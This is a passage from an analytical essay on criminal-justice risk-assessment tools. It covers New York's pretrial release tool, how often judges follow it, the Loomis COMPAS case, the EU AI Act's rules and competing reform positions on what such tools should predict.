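Goh and colleagues conclude that judges give too much weight to criminal history and unstable housing, which the score already includes, and they recommend training. But judges also seem to worry about what a person might do with a gun, which the tool leaves out and the law does not accept as a reason for bail. In the study's data, when the tool recommended release in violent felony cases, judges followed it for 48 percent of people charged with assault and 11 percent of people charged with firearm or weapon offences. Fear of missed hearings is a poor explanation for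 this gap, because people facing violent felony charges are more likely than others to return to court.

The law itself is unclear about the goal. Its stated purpose is to secure the person's return to court, but since 2022 it has also required judges to consider any history of using or possessing firearms and whether the alleged crime involved serious harm. A tool designed for the stated purpose can therefore miss factors that judges must consider.

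Goh and colleagues can't tell whether judges consulted the recommendations. In misdemeanor cases, judges' decisions matched 83 percent of release recommendations, but judges might have released the same people without the tool. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency updated the appearance rates behind the tool in March 2026 (*Updating the Data*, 2026). More recent rates make the estimates more accurate, but they do not change the tool's purpose or the judges'.

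### Why poor targets persist

Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that tools are flawed because nobody has had to fix them. A vendor usually knows much more about its product than the court or prison that buys it, and may have different interests. It can also define the problem in whatever way is easiest to solve. For instance, agencies often choose people for social programmes by their predicted risk of crime, when it would be more useful to predict who would benefit most. A buyer without statisticians can't easily notice the difference, and few vendors have to test a tool properly before selling it. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration requires a series of randomised trials before a new medicine reaches patients.

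Audits for bias don't necessarily solve this. Narayanan describes companies that advertise that their automated hiring software has passed such audits, but have not allowed independent tests of whether it predicts job performance. A risk tool could similarly produce equal scores for every group while predicting something a court has no reason to care about.

New York City avoided some of these problems by commissioning its own tool. The builders had two research teams check each other's work, consulted an outside advisory council and published every point value. The agency also met 16 organisations that work with people who have been arrested. The changes Peterson lists after those meetings concern the wording of the report, the interviews and extra services, although the builders say consultation also influenced the rules for recommendations. Building the tool required about 1.85 million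 arrest records from several agencies, which a small county does not have. Such a county will probably have to adopt a tool built elsewhere and accept its choice of which outcome to predict.

### What the law asks about the target

The leading American case on risk tools at sentencing dealt little with what the tools predict. In 2013, police in Wisconsin found Eric Loomis driving a car used in a shooting. He pleaded guilty to charges that included fleeing an officer, and the judge considered his high COMPAS score before sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a formula that the tool's maker kept secret, and that the tool improperly took his sex into account.

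Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case the next year. Judges in Wisconsin may consider a COMPAS score, but it must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The court also required written warnings to judges about the secret formula, the use of group data to judge an individual, doubts about racial fairness, the lack of a validation study in Wisconsin, and the fact that the developers did not design COMPAS for sentencing. The last warning comes close to addressing whether the tool fits the decision, but the court did not require a warning that "recidivism" in validation studies often means an arrest.

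New York's bail law goes further by requiring that a tool be free from discrimination by race, sex and other protected characteristics, and that researchers validate it and regularly repeat the validation. The law also states that the purpose of bail is return to court, which implies that tools should be validated against that outcome. If a law required validation without naming an outcome, a vendor could choose whichever one its tool predicts best.

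The European Union's AI Act goes further by banning some predictions. Since 2 February 2025, no one may use an AI system that relies solely on profiling a person or assessing their personality to predict whether they will commit a crime. Tools that assess the risk of offending or reoffending on a broader basis, such as past criminal behaviour, count as high-risk when used by law enforcement authorities, which the Act defines to include bodies that carry out criminal penalties, such as prison services. AI systems that help judges to interpret facts and apply the law are also high-risk.

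For high-risk systems, the Act requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent, and to examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. For example, a developer would have to state that it is using a return to prison as a proxy for a new crime. The Act sets no standard for how accurate a proxy must be. It may not cover a simple points checklist, because its definition of an AI system excludes rules written solely by people. Under the original text, the high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

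American agencies can also use a voluntary, step-by-step decision framework for buying and deploying AI, published in March 2026 by a task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, a US think tank. The Council's *Critical Case Studies* (2026) applies the framework to three hypothetical uses, including tools that classify state prisoners. It explains that the same technology raises different questions depending on its purpose, its users, the people it affects, its data and the agency's capacity for oversight. Asking these questions is a sensible way to expose a mismatch between a tool and a goal, but the Council has no power to make an agency use the framework or to stop a purchase that fails it.

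### Four positions on reform

Ludwig and Mullainathan would build the tools better, while the Partnership on AI would require developers to meet strict conditions first. Ben Green, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, argues in the book *Algorithmic Realism* (2026) for judging tools by their effects on the world. Others would stop using predictions to detain or punish people.

| Position | Main reason | What it has difficulty with |
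|---|---|---|
| Build better tools | Poor design causes most failures, and a formula is easier to repair than a judge | Judges may not follow a repaired tool |
| Meet strict conditions first | Without corrected data, nobody knows what a score means | Judges keep making predictions in the meantime |
| Judge the effects | A tool that looks good on paper can fail in use | People disagree about which effects are good |
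| Stop detaining and punishing by prediction | Even an accurate forecast may not justify confinement | Banning the tool does not stop the judge from predicting |

New York's experience supports the first position but also shows its limits. The builders produced a transparent tool that predicts a legally relevant outcome and recommends release at nearly the same rate for each group. But in violent felony cases where the tool recommended release on recognizance, judges did not grant it 70 percent of the time.

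The Partnership's conditions are hardest to meet for tools that predict crime. To check whether a correction to arrest data worked, researchers need a trustworthy measure of offending, and if they had one, they could train the tool on it instead. In practice, then, the conditions would rule out most of these tools for now. The conditions are much easier to meet for a tool that predicts court appearance, where the main task is to record why people miss hearings.

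Green developed his view through practical work. In an interview for Hendrix (2026), *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, he recalls helping to build a model for Memphis to identify which properties needed investment. The city lacked the money to act on the model's predictions and the staff to keep the software running. His later research on how people use algorithms found that a tool can score well on accuracy and fairness and still fail because its users misunderstand it or don't want the information. Applied to New York, this approach would put less weight on the AUC and more on who ended up in jail. But measuring effects doesn't avoid the problem of labels, because a county that counts rearrests to see whether a tool made the public safer relies on the same police records as the tool's developers.

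Narayanan also wants researchers to study the whole system of decisions, including whether people can get an explanation of a decision and appeal it. He asks whether the use of COMPAS would have been just if the investigation had found no racial gap. Critics of detention based on risk say that it treats people as dangers to contain rather than as responsible agents who can choose to obey the law, and that it shifts the aim of justice from rehabilitation to incapacitation. Narayanan considers the debate worth having but doesn't take a side. Better labels can't settle it, because the critics' objection would apply even if the predictions were perfect.

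Concern about bias also led the Pretrial Justice Institute to withdraw its support for widespread adoption of the tools, according to a paper from the Supreme Court of Ohio. The paper says the same concern prevented support for requiring them across Ohio, where judges may still choose to use one. NAPSA (2024) replies that most studies of pretrial tools have found no bias, and that the rest recommended adjustments and further validation. NAPSA represents the agencies that run these tools, and a study that tests for bias by comparing predictions with rearrests can miss bias in the arrests themselves. Still, its reply counts against the claim that research has shown all such tools to be unfair.

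If a court stops using a tool but judges still detain people they consider dangerous, the judges are still making predictions, but without a published formula that anyone can test. Someone who objects to confinement based on predicted crime should therefore object whether a judge or a formula makes the prediction. New York's bail law bars both by ruling out danger as a ground for bail, though it allows a tool that predicts court appearance. But the 11 percent figure for weapon charges suggests that such a rule is hard to enforce.

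### Who should set the objective?

Deciding whether a risk of future crime can justify jail, and for which crimes, means deciding when the state may take away a person's freedom. An elected legislature is better placed to decide this than a vendor, and voters can remove it if they dislike the decision. But the data often can't support the legislature's choice. If it asks for a forecast of serious violence, for example, the developers should tell it how many people a court would have to jail to prevent one violent offence, so that it can reconsider.

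Deciding who should set thresholds is harder. New York's designers based theirs on the number of missed hearings the city already tolerated, which avoided a political argument but treated the judges' past practice as the right standard. A city council could instead decide how many needless detentions it would accept to avoid one missed hearing. If it accepted no more than two, the court should detain only people with at least a one in three chance of missing court, assuming detention would prevent it.

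Judges would still need to be able to depart from any such rule, giving a short written reason each time. In New York, judges' reasons for refusing release to people on weapon charges would show whether the disagreement is about how likely those people are to miss court or about the law.
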